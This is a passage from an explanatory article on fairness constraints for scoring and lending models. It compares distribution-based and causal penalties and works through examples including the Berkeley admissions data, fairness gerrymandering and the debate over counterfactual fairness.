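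A developer may prefer to allow some difference. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, limit the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to a chosen tolerance. With two groups and squared error, the choice of distance determines who is affected:

- W₂ shrinks the difference between the groups by the same proportion at every rank.
- W₁ subtracts the same amount from the difference at every rank and sets small differences to zero.
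- W∞, the largest difference at any rank, caps the big differences and leaves the small ones alone.

They applied the method to income predictions for 207,019 Californian adults, comparing White with non-White people. At the strictest setting, the distance on new data fell by more than 90%, while R², the share of variation in log income that the model explains, fell by 0.0078 from 0.582. Stopping about halfway avoided about 60% of that loss. The tolerance holds exactly only for the curves fitted to the calibration data, so predictions for new people can exceed it.

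For a lender with a high cut-off, differences among low scores may not matter. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires identical distributions only above a threshold. In the opening example, a lender could set the threshold at 0.70 and require 9.1% of each group to score above it. The method would give the top 9.1% of each group the same distribution of scores and lower the next 6.8% of group 0 to exactly 0.70. Everyone else, about seven people in eight, would keep their original score.

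Le Nhat and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any data and any starting model. For any score past the threshold, the expected difference between groups in the share of people scoring below it is at most a constant divided by √(N × the smallest group's share), where N is the number of people used for calibration, whose outcomes need not be known. A penalty added when training a neural network has no comparable guarantee.

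All three methods adjust a finished model's scores and require each new person's group membership, so most US lenders can't use them.

### How much data the alternatives need

One argument for the simple penalty is that estimating two means takes much less data than estimating two distributions. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 100 people are enough to estimate a group's mean to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, estimating the group's acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points takes 385 people for one cut-off chosen in advance and, by a standard statistical bound, about 740 for all cut-offs at once.

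The difference is therefore large but not overwhelming, and in both cases halving the error takes four times as much data. Le Nhat and colleagues' guarantee improves at the same rate. Feng and colleagues' general result can require more data, about seven times as much under the weakest smoothness their theorem allows. They also point out that estimating a separate curve for each group can be unstable when a group is small, which is one reason their method estimates a single shared curve.

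The reply is more convincing for training in small batches. If 2.3% of a group score above the 0.70 cut-off, a batch with 32 of its members will contain none of these high scorers nearly half the time. The group's mean score in that batch will be noisy, but it can still be calculated.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, the simpler mean-gap penalty reduced disparities less than the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on the smallest dataset, COMPAS, which had 6,172 criminal defendants. The mean-gap penalty left a gap in positive predictions of 5.8 points between men and women and 8.7 points between racial groups. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty left gaps of 1.3 and 1.8 points, with about the same accuracy or slightly better.

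### Errors that cancel

Two groups can have equal average scores because the model makes opposite mistakes about their members. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines one penalty that allows such mistakes to cancel and another that does not. Both compare every member of one group with every member of the other, and give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. The group penalty averages the weighted differences in score and then squares the result, while the individual penalty squares each difference before averaging.

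This example gives the four applicants new scores. Ada and Cleo repaid their loans, while Ben and Dev defaulted. A pair counts only if both applicants had the same outcome.

| Pair | Outcome | Group 1 score | Group 0 score | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Cleo | repaid | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.09 |
| Ben and Dev | defaulted | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

The differences add up to zero, so the group penalty is zero. Both groups average 0.55, so the squared-gap penalty is also zero. The individual penalty is 0.18/4 = 0.045, because the formula divides by all four pairs across the groups. The model underrated Cleo, who repaid, and overrated Dev, who did not, and only the individual penalty reflects either mistake.

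If every pair has the same weight, the group penalty becomes the squared mean gap. The individual penalty becomes the squared mean gap plus the variance of the scores in each group, so it would penalize a lender for telling good risks from bad ones. Weighting pairs by outcome avoids most of this problem but relies on the recorded outcomes being fair.

The individual penalty prevents cancellation but reduces accuracy. No real model perfectly separates people who repay from people who default, so in practice the penalty reaches zero only when everybody gets the same score. In tests on six datasets, Berk and colleagues found that their models approached the best constant prediction as λ rose. The loss of accuracy along the way varied a great deal between datasets. It was mild for criminal sentencing and rose steadily for law students' exam results.

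### Subgroups

Three of Berk's co-authors (Michael Kearns, Seth Neel and Aaron Roth) and Zhiwei Steven Wu described a related failure in 2018, which they called fairness gerrymandering. A model can treat two groups equally overall while treating parts of them very differently. Their example is a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. Here is a milder version with average scores and four subgroups of equal size.

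| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| White | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The mean gap is zero by both race and sex, so adding a squared-gap penalty for each would change nothing. Penalties on whole distributions can fail in the same way. If everyone scores exactly their subgroup's average, half of Black people and half of white people score 0.80 and the rest score 0.40, so the score distributions for the two races are identical.

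Comparing all four subgroups solves this problem for two attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups, and a dataset of 10,000 people would have fewer than ten in each on average. Kearns and colleagues showed that even finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally intractable in the worst case. In practice, they train a second model to search for a badly treated subgroup, correct the first model, and repeat.

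The choice of groups matters even with a single attribute. When Wang and colleagues divided their Californian data into White, Black and Asian adults, the largest distance at every tolerance they tried was between the Black and Asian groups. A developer would have missed it by comparing each minority only with the White majority, or by pooling all non-White people into one group.

### Constraints that miss the decision

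Many fairness methods aim for equal decisions but train on a smoother substitute. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that a model can satisfy many of these substitutes and still make very unequal decisions. One such substitute is the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which limits the gap in mean logits.

Suppose nine people in group 1 have a logit of −1 and one has a logit of 9. In group 0, nine people have a logit of 1 and one has a logit of −9. Both groups average zero because the one extreme logit in each offsets the other nine, so the constraint holds exactly. A lender that approves everyone with a positive logit will still approve 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 0.

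Averaging scores instead of logits limits the influence of extreme cases, because every score is between 0 and 1. In this example the mean scores are 0.34 and 0.66, so the squared-gap penalty would push them together. But the penalty is zero when the groups have equal mean scores and differ only in spread, as in the opening example.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg's own method still trains with a smooth substitute, but it searches over the penalty weight and checks the gap in the model's actual decisions at each step. A developer using the squared-gap penalty can similarly choose λ by measuring the acceptance-rate gap on separate data, at the cut-off the lender will use. When the groups' scores have different spreads, the best λ may be much smaller than the one that equalises the means. In the lending example, with original averages of 0.60 and 0.40, the approval rates at a cut-off of 0.70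 are equal when the penalty has closed only a third of the gap in means. Both rates are then about 9.1%, and the average scores still differ by 0.13.

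## Direct effects, indirect effects and the part of a gap that may be justified

Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment of people who are alike in relevant ways. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example of a lender that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female applicants.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
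|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At every income level in this example, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan. The overall rates are equal only because the women earn more. Splitting the gap by cause shows why the 20-point difference doesn't appear in the averages.

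### Three nodes and four effects

In a causal graph, an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first could change the second. The simplest graph for lending has three nodes: group membership S, the features X (here just income) and the outcome Y, which can be the lender's decision, the borrower's repayment or a model's score. Arrows run from S to X, from X to Y, and from S straight to Y. Group membership can therefore affect the outcome indirectly, through income, and directly, by any route that doesn't pass through the listed features.

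Let Y(s, x) be the outcome a person would have as a member of group s with features x, and let X(s) be the features that person would have in group s. E[ ] is the average over the population. With men as group 1, the effects are as follows.

| Effect of S | What it compares | In symbols | Loan example (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone as a man and everyone as a woman, with incomes changing too | E[Y(1, X(1))] − E[Y(0, X(0))] | 50 − 50 = 0 |
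| Controlled direct, at income x | Being a man and being a woman, with income fixed at x | E[Y(1, x)] − E[Y(0, x)] | +20 at each income |
| Natural direct | Women's incomes with men's treatment, and women's incomes with women's treatment | E[Y(1, X(0))] − E[Y(0, X(0))] | 70 − 50 = +20 |
| Natural indirect | Men's treatment with men's incomes, and men's treatment with women's incomes | E[Y(1, X(1))] − E[Y(1, X(0))] | 50 − 70 = −20 |

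The 70 comes from applying men's approval rates to women's incomes: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 40. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the term they share cancels. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure the indirect effect in the other direction, from men's features to women's, so they subtract it.

The mean gap equals the total effect only if group membership and the outcome have no common cause. Di Stefano and colleagues argue that this is often a fair assumption, since sensitive attributes are usually fixed at birth. Plečko and Bareinboim allow for confounders, which are characteristics that go along with group membership without resulting from it. They call the difference between a group's observed average and E[Y(s, X(s))] the spurious effect, so

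mean gap = total effect + spurious effect for group 1 − spurious effect for group 0.

Suppose 80% of borrowers repay in one region and 60% in another, whatever their group. Suppose also that 70% of group 1 but only 40% of group 0 live in the first region. Group 1's repayment rate is then 74% and group 0's is 68%. If group membership does not affect where people live, the whole 6-point gap is spurious, and the total effect of group membership on repayment is zero.

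### A zero gap can hide two effects

Closing the whole gap only makes the direct and indirect effects add up to zero, so both can remain. In the loan table they already cancel, so a penalty on the squared gap in approval rates would be zero and give the lender no reason to change anything.

The penalty would even rise if the lender removed the direct effect of sex. Suppose the lender approved 70% of people with high incomes, 50% with medium incomes and 30% with low incomes, regardless of sex. Ghassemi and colleagues call this conditional demographic parity, meaning that decisions don't depend on group among people who share a legitimate feature such as income. The lender would then approve 60% of women and 40% of men, and the squared gap would rise from 0 to 0.04.

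A linear model shows what the penalty does when the two effects don't initially cancel. Suppose group 1 earns $10,000 more on average, each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, and being in group 1 adds another 0.05. The groups are the same size, and incomes within each group have a standard deviation of $20,000. The last column gives the increase in mean squared error compared with the original model.

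| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Mean gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Direct effect removed | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |
| Gap closed by a group-aware model | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| Both effects removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0456 |

With a large λ, a group-aware model trained with the squared-gap penalty ends up in the third row, where a deduction for being in group 1 offsets the effect of income. If the original model had no direct effect, the penalty would create one. Some people would call this compensation and others discrimination, but both effects remain. To remove them, the model would have to ignore income, which would reduce accuracy about eight times as much. A group-blind model with income as its only feature would end up in the last row, because it has no other way to close the gap.

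### Berkeley in 1973

The best-known example of the reverse case, a large gap with little or no direct effect, comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues found that the difference largely disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

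Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, reanalysed a public dataset that covers the six largest departments.

| Department | Male applicants | Men admitted | Female applicants | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
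| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Men's overall admission rate was 14 points higher than women's. If women had applied to the departments they chose but each department had admitted them at its rate for men, 30.2% would have got in instead of 30.4%. The natural direct effect is therefore about −0.1 points, and the indirect effect, through choice of department, accounts for the entire gap.

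This figure is near zero because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Department A favoured women by 20 points, while C and E favoured men by 3 or 4 points and had many more female applicants. Chance could easily explain the differences in C and E, but not the one in A. Bhadane and colleagues warn generally that a natural direct effect of zero can hide departments that discriminate in opposite directions.

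The direct effect also depends on which group's choices of department are used as the baseline. If men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at women's rates, 51.6% would have got in instead of 44.5%. By that calculation, the direct effect favours women by 7 points, because so many men applied to department A. Anyone who reports a natural direct effect should therefore say which group's features it uses.

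The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis because comparing men and women within a department assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If only the best-prepared women applied to engineering, for example, equal admission rates there would suggest that the department held women to a higher standard.

Bhadane and colleagues allowed for hidden common causes of this kind and concluded that the data leave the question of fairness "undecidable". They tested an inequality that must hold if sex had no direct effect on admission. For each department, they calculated the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and took the larger. They did the same for applicants who were refused. If sex had no direct effect, the two numbers can't add up to more than 1. The data passed easily, but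 the rates at which men and women applied to each department guaranteed that they would. Department C attracted 12% of the men and 32% of the women, so even if it had admitted every man and refused every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44. The other departments' sums would have been lower still. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that Berkeley was fair, and shows only that an unrestricted hidden cause could explain almost any pattern of admissions.

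### Which differences count as explained

Even if department choice explains Berkeley's gap, people can disagree about whether it justifies the gap. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a feature "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. From what they call the sceptic's viewpoint, every path from group to decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving feature. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. Both viewpoints allow some differences between groups. Ghassemi and colleagues trace this idea, which predates its causal version, to work by Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders in 2011 and 2013 on features that explain part of a gap.

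The opposing side wants to close the whole gap. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace the disagreement to different beliefs about the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from the available measurements, such as test scores. The two worldviews that Di Stefano and colleagues contrasted are "what you see is what you get", the belief that the measurements are accurate, and "we're all equal", the belief that the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities.

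The assumption that "we're all equal" has two versions. In one, the groups are equal and the recorded difference is a measurement error. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that some verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, function differently for African American test-takers. In the other version, the difference is real but comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as a poor local school, so the decision-maker should disregard it. Friedler and colleagues prove that equalising the groups' outcomes avoids discrimination, in their sense, if the groups are equal. If they aren't, equalising outcomes can discriminate against the group that actually performs better.

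The measurement version is strongest when the outcome may be mismeasured. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting reoffending from arrest records. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are 30% and 20%. Earlier arrests contain the same distortion, so adjusting for them would make this gap look explained. Closing the gap completely would be the better correction.

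Lending is different because repayment data come from the lender's own accounts, which record a missed payment the same way whoever misses it. Credit files can still be less complete for one group, and a lender never learns how the people it refused would have repaid. But a lender that wants to close the whole gap in repayment scores will usually have to rely on the second version, that the difference is real but undeserved.

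*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives the example of a business owner whose business is more likely to fail because of prejudice in the local community. A loan on equal terms could leave the owner struggling with debt, and someone has to bear the cost of any defaults. Silva suggests spreading the risk, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks.

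Collecting more data of the same kind can't settle the dispute, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no criterion based only on groups, features, scores and outcomes can determine in general whether a model discriminates through an unaccepted causal path. This limit applies to both the squared gap and conditional demographic parity. A developer who wants to leave part of the gap in place therefore has to defend a causal graph and a list of acceptable features.

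### Testing income and postcode

Di Stefano and colleagues would leave indirect effects alone, provided that the features carrying them are "fair". They set three conditions:

1. Nobody measured the feature before the sensitive attribute.
2. The feature does not directly measure a discriminatory attribute, either alone or in combination with others.
3. The feature is relevant to the problem.

If the sensitive attribute is race, they would typically accept an applicant's income but not the applicant's blood pressure or mother's race.

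Income meets all three conditions. It comes long after birth, is a poor predictor of race by itself and affects whether someone can repay. But none of the conditions concerns how a feature came about. If employers underpay one group, its members will have lower incomes, and a lender that treats income as fair will pass on the employers' discrimination. The conditions therefore suit someone who trusts the data and is content to judge people by their present circumstances.

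Postcode is harder to judge. An adult's current postcode passes the first condition, and probably the third, since local unemployment and house prices can affect repayment. Whether it passes the second depends on the city. Where 95% of an area's residents belong to one group, a postcode almost identifies a resident's race, but in a well-mixed city it reveals little. The words "in combination" make the condition stricter, because many weak hints together can reveal someone's group. Read literally, the condition could disqualify most of the features in a large dataset. Di Stefano and colleagues don't say how much a feature may reveal, although their method assumes that no combination of features identifies anyone's group with certainty.

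Other researchers place postcode elsewhere in the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim list it as an example of a confounder, a variable that group membership does not influence. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) treats it as a possible proxy and cites redlining, in which US banks denied loans to certain racial groups based on where they lived. If discrimination also limited where families could live, race influenced postcode, and postcode belongs on the indirect path.

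How a feature is classified changes the size of the direct effect. Suppose that, of a gap of 0.15, 0.04 runs through income, 0.06 runs through postcode, and 0.05 remains when both are fixed. If postcode is a fair feature, the direct effect is 0.05. If the lender removes postcode from the list of fair features, the direct effect becomes 0.11, because Di Stefano and colleagues count everything that runs through unlisted features as direct. If postcode is a confounder, its 0.06 is not an effect of race.

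Grabowicz and colleagues propose limiting how much a feature may count, rather than either allowing or excluding it. In their example, a loan clerk sets interest rates by salary and race and ignores postcode. A model trained on the clerk's decisions without race will give postcode some weight, in proportion to its correlation with race, while a model trained with race will give it none. They therefore propose learning each feature's influence with race included, then removing the influence of race and leaving the others unchanged. A postcode could keep the weight that local house prices justify, without the extra weight it would gain as a proxy for race.

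This is more convincing than judging postcode the same way in every case, and it fits how US law treats such features. Grabowicz and colleagues note that the law may allow a feature associated with race if it serves a business necessity, which courts decide case by case. They also cite research that people tend to regard features as fair when they reflect a choice. That helps to explain why using department choice seems more acceptable than using postcode, although people aren't entirely free to choose either.

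### Whether sex or race can be a cause

A direct effect of sex is the result of changing someone's sex while holding their features fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this makes no sense for a social category. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that any one mechanism could be changed without changing the others. In the Berkeley graph, sex is a separate trait that causes people to choose certain departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that such patterns, including the association of mathematics with men, are part of what sex means as a social status.

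They compare it to being Catholic. Sunday Mass, the papacy and belief in the resurrection are parts of Catholicism rather than effects of it. Without them it would be a different religion, so it is unclear what "the effect of being Catholic, apart from all of these" could be. They think researchers should first set out what makes up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

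Defenders of causal methods have several replies. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, point out that an experimenter can sometimes change the race that a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the name on a job application. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on proxies such as names instead of on race itself. Silva argues that even if no single intervention controls every aspect of race, some meaningful aspect of it could still be a cause.

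These replies work best for direct effects. With a group-aware model, the lender can simply change the value of S, keep the other inputs fixed and recalculate the score. Indirect effects are more exposed to the objection, because changing the name on a form doesn't show what a woman would have earned as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also think that most interpretations of the name experiments make the same mistake about what sex and race are. But the loan table shows a 20-point lead in approvals whether or not anyone calls it an effect of sex, so a developer who accepts the objection can still report that lead and try to reduce it.

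### Fairness by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of causal definitions. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its members' preparation and test scores. For every causal definition they tried, a different admissions policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from that group. They then proved that, under mild conditions, this is almost always true for most of the definitions.

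The result applies to decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank them within each group, and who differ only in how much they value diversity. All of them would prefer the other policy to the causally fair one. This doesn't mean that causal fairness leaves everyone worse off, because the applicants who lose their places under the other policy might not prefer it, and neither might someone who believes that race should not affect a decision even if the results would be better.

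Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same prediction or decision if they had belonged to the other group and their features had changed as a result. In the simulation, the only policy that met this requirement was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Di Stefano and colleagues use the same name for their narrower condition on direct effects.

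To see why, take the applicant with the best chance of admission. The definition requires this chance to equal the average chance of all the people the applicant might have been in the other group. If those people could have had any test score, their average can be this high only if every one of them has the same chance as the applicant. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must have that chance too.

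The conclusion depends on test scores varying unpredictably between the real and imagined worlds. If belonging to the other group would add the same number of points to everyone's score, a separate cut-off for each group would also satisfy the definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such regularity to be rare. The argument also doesn't apply to a rule that removes only the direct effect. Test scores are held fixed when measuring the direct effect, so a college can admit people by score as long as it treats equal scores equally.

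They also prove that a policy uses a separate cut-off for each group unless there is another policy that all their decision-makers would prefer. A group-aware model with a squared-gap penalty and squared-error loss also leads to separate cut-offs, because it shifts every score in a group by the same amount. In this respect the simple penalty does better than counterfactual fairness, at least where the law permits a group-aware model.

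### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that counterfactual fairness is very nearly equivalent to demographic parity. If the two were equivalent, a developer could equalise the distributions of scores without needing a causal graph. One half of their argument is uncontroversial in the basic case. If a model uses only background traits that are independent of group, its predictions are independent of group too. Silva accepts this, but notes that predictions can depend on group when the model also uses characteristics that are associated with group membership but not caused by it.

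The other half is contested. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as an estimate of a hidden trait. This trait has the same distribution in both groups, and a second predictor that outputs the trait gives the same answer whichever group we imagine the person belongs to. The second predictor is therefore counterfactually fair under a causal model built for this purpose.

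Silva objects that labelling a number computed from the data as a real trait does not make it one. His counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's test score is from their own group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get as members of one group and as members of the other. If ρ is 1, someone one standard deviation above their group's average would also have been one standard deviation above average in the other group, so the prediction would be the same. If ρ is 0.5, they would on average have been only half a standard deviation above, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

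Silva is right about the general claim. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and their theorem depends on the freedom to choose that model. This freedom is still a practical problem for causal methods. Nobody belongs to both groups, so no one can estimate ρ from data, and a developer could pick a convenient value that no one could prove wrong.

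The interpretation of the linear example depends on the same assumption. If belonging to group 1 adds exactly $10,000 to each member's income, the group-aware model that closes the mean gap is also counterfactually fair, because its deduction cancels what each person gained. If membership adds $30,000 for some people and nothing for others, the model still makes the same deduction for all of them, so it is not counterfactually fair even though the mean gap is zero.

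## Causal penalties: how they are built and what they removed in tests

Developers use a causal penalty to remove the direct effect of group membership while keeping its indirect effects. Di Stefano and colleagues designed theirs for group-blind models. These models have no group variable, S, to change, and they absorb any direct effect through the features that predict group membership.

### The 2020 penalty, step by step

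Suppose the groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 0 have a long credit history. Half of the people in group 0 with short histories repay. A long history adds 10 percentage points to the repayment rate, and being in group 1 adds another 12 points whatever the history. Those 12 points are the direct effect. The method then has five steps:

1. Estimate everyone's propensity score, b(x), from the features. Here it is 0.8 for people with long histories and 0.2 for the rest.
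2. Regress the recorded outcomes on propensity and group. This gives repayment = 0.467 + 0.167 × b(x) + 0.12 × S.
3. Build a "fair target" by taking half of the direct effect away from group 1 and giving half to group 0. The target is 0.527 + 0.167 × b(x), with no group term.
4. At each training step, regress the model's current scores on propensity and group in the same way.
5. Penalise any remaining group term, and any slope on propensity that is steeper than the target's.

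In this simple version,

penalty = (coefficient on S)² + (slope on b(x) − target slope)²,

and the second term counts only when the model's slope is steeper than the target's. A fuller version adds powers of b(x) and lets the group term vary with it. Di Stefano and colleagues used the simple version for their synthetic and credit data, and let the group term vary for the Adult census data.

Regressing the scores on all the features would also isolate the direct effect, but the software would have to repeat the regression at every training step, and the computation grows with the square of the number of features. With the credit data's 58 features, the regression would have 60 coefficients instead of three and take roughly 400 times as much computation.

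The shortcut pools everyone who has the same propensity score. Suppose two kinds of applicant both have a propensity score of 0.5, and being in group 1 adds 10 points for one kind and subtracts 10 for the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the regression will show no direct effect. Di Stefano and colleagues therefore assume that the direct effect is roughly constant among people with the same propensity score.

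### Why the slope matters more than the group term

A group-blind model trained on these data will give 0.696 to people with long histories and 0.524 to everyone else, because those are their repayment rates. If the developer regresses these scores on propensity and group (S), the coefficient on S is zero. Among people with the same propensity score, the features have the same distribution in both groups, and a blind model's scores depend only on the features. With exact propensity scores, the first term of the penalty is therefore zero before training starts.

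The second term produces the entire correction. The two scores differ by 0.172 and the two propensities by 0.6, so the model's slope is 0.287, while the target's is 0.167. The excess of 0.12 equals the direct effect. The model raises the scores of people with long histories because they probably belong to group 1, and the cap on the slope removes that increase. With a large λ, the advantage of a long history falls from 0.172 to about 0.10, its real value.

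The slope also has a simple connection to the mean gap. For any group-blind model, given exact propensity scores,

mean gap = slope on b(x) × Var(b)/(p₀p₁).

In the example, Var(b)/(p₀p₁) is 0.36, so the mean gap is 0.287 × 0.36, or 0.103, for the blind model and 0.060 for the target. The simple causal penalty is therefore proportional to (mean gap − 0.060)². It is the squared-gap penalty, except that it pushes the gap towards 0.060, the part that runs through credit history, instead of towards zero. A developer who used the squared-gap penalty with a λ that left a gap of 0.060 would end up with the same model.

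The causal calculation is still useful, because nobody would know to stop at 0.060 without it. Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, considered allowing some of the gap to remain, or tuning λ to leave the justified part. They rejected both because the size of the justified part is unknown and ordinary validation doesn't reveal it.

This also partly answers the objection that the adjustment is lazy. The causal penalty still adjusts people's scores according to how much they resemble group 1, so a member of group 0 with a long history loses points. But she loses only the points she got because a long history is a proxy for group membership, and keeps the 10 she got because it is a sign of reliability.

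The rule that only a steeper slope counts has a flaw. In the earlier example, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan at every income, but women earned more. The fair target approves 70%, 50% and 30% of people with high, medium and low incomes. A blind model trained on the lender's decisions would give 63%, 50% and 37%, because high earners are mostly women and the lender treated women worse. Its slope on propensity is −0.36, against −0.56 for the target. Since that is less steep, the penalty is zero, and women's average score stays at 56% instead of rising to 60%. The penalty does nothing in a case where the direct and indirect effects oppose each other, which is also where the mean gap is most misleading. Penalising any departure from the target slope, in either direction, would fix this.

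The equivalence is only approximate when propensity scores are estimated. A flexible model such as boosted trees may find signs of group membership that the logistic regression in step 1 missed, and the group term can then pick up some of them. Letting the group term vary with propensity can also produce a nonzero coefficient when the scores follow a curve.

### The one head-to-head test

Di Stefano and colleagues compared their two penalties only once, on 100,000 synthetic records with 16 features. Ten "safe" features affected the outcome and were unrelated to group. Four "indirect" features affected the outcome and averaged one standard deviation higher in group 1. Two proxies had the same group difference but no effect on the outcome. Each safe or indirect feature had a true weight of 0.25 on the log-odds of a good outcome, and being in group 1 directly added 1.25.

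With equally large groups, a guess at someone's group from the six indirect features and proxies would be right about 89% of the time, so a blind model could easily absorb the direct effect through them.

As λ rose, the causal penalty drove the proxies' weights towards zero and brought the indirect features' weights close to their true values. The squared-gap penalty closed nearly all of the acceptance-rate gap, but it generally gave lower accuracy and left the weights far from their true values.

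The formula for blind models explains both results. The six informative features are equally predictive of group, so a blind model spreads the direct effect evenly over them. To a first approximation, either penalty then subtracts the same amount from all six weights. The causal penalty stops subtracting when the proxies reach zero and the indirect features return to 0.25. The squared-gap penalty continues until, by a rough linear calculation, the weights are about 0.08 for each indirect feature and −0.17 for each proxy, so the model would lower people's scores for features that have no effect on the outcome.

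The test favoured the causal penalty because the researchers generated the data from the causal graph that the method assumes. The data had no hidden causes, and the developer knew which features carried indirect effects. The squared-gap penalty's lower accuracy is also expected, since it removes more of the gap. A fairer comparison would have set both penalties to leave the same gap, where theory predicts little difference between them.

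The paper's summary of its datasets gives a gap of 0.54 between the groups' rates of good outcomes, but anyone who follows the published recipe will get a smaller one. In group 0 the log-odds are symmetric around zero, so half the group has a good outcome and the gap can be at most 0.50. In group 1 the log-odds average 2.25, which makes the rate about 87% and the gap about 0.37. Either the recipe or the figure of 0.54 must be wrong. The pattern in the weights doesn't depend on which is wrong, but calculations that start from either gap might.

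### Census and credit data

The other two tests cover only the causal penalty. In the Adult data (48,842 people, with gender as the sensitive attribute), Di Stefano and colleagues left out race, marital status, native country and relationship, which left nine features. The credit data came from the current accounts of 71,809 people, and the sensitive attribute was being over or under 50. The lender in this test approved people whose estimated chance of not defaulting was above 0.85. Precision here is the share of approved people who did not default.

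| Data and model | Performance, λ = 0 to 0.975 | Acceptance-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | accuracy 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | accuracy 0.82 to 0.81 | 0.09 to 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | precision 0.96 to 0.89 | 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | precision 0.86 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.04 |

The third row has by far the largest reduction in the gap, and also the largest drop in performance. Di Stefano and colleagues describe the reductions in performance as small, but a fall in precision from 0.96 to 0.89 means that defaults among approved customers rose from 4% to 11%, which a lender with thin margins might not survive. Precision also doesn't measure how many people got credit.

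The penalty hardly changed logistic regression. Di Stefano and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the capacity to absorb the direct effect of age from the other features, so the penalty had little to remove. This is plausible, and it means a lender should check how much direct effect a blind model has picked up before adding a penalty to remove it.

These tests do not include the squared-gap penalty, so they can't show whether it would have reached a gap of 0.09 with a smaller or larger loss of predictive performance. They also can't show whether the remaining gap is the part that runs through fair features, because nobody knows the true direct effect in real data. The paper reports that the slope and group terms moved towards their targets, but the penalty directly rewards that movement. It would have been more informative to train a group-aware model on the penalised scores and measure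 how much its predictions changed with S.

### Comparing similar people, or reweighting them

A simpler way to keep the justified part of a gap is to list the explanatory features, those that can justify a difference in scores, and compare people who are alike in them. With a single feature such as income, it is enough to measure the gap separately at each income level. With many features, the developer can use them to estimate propensity scores and compare people with similar propensity scores.

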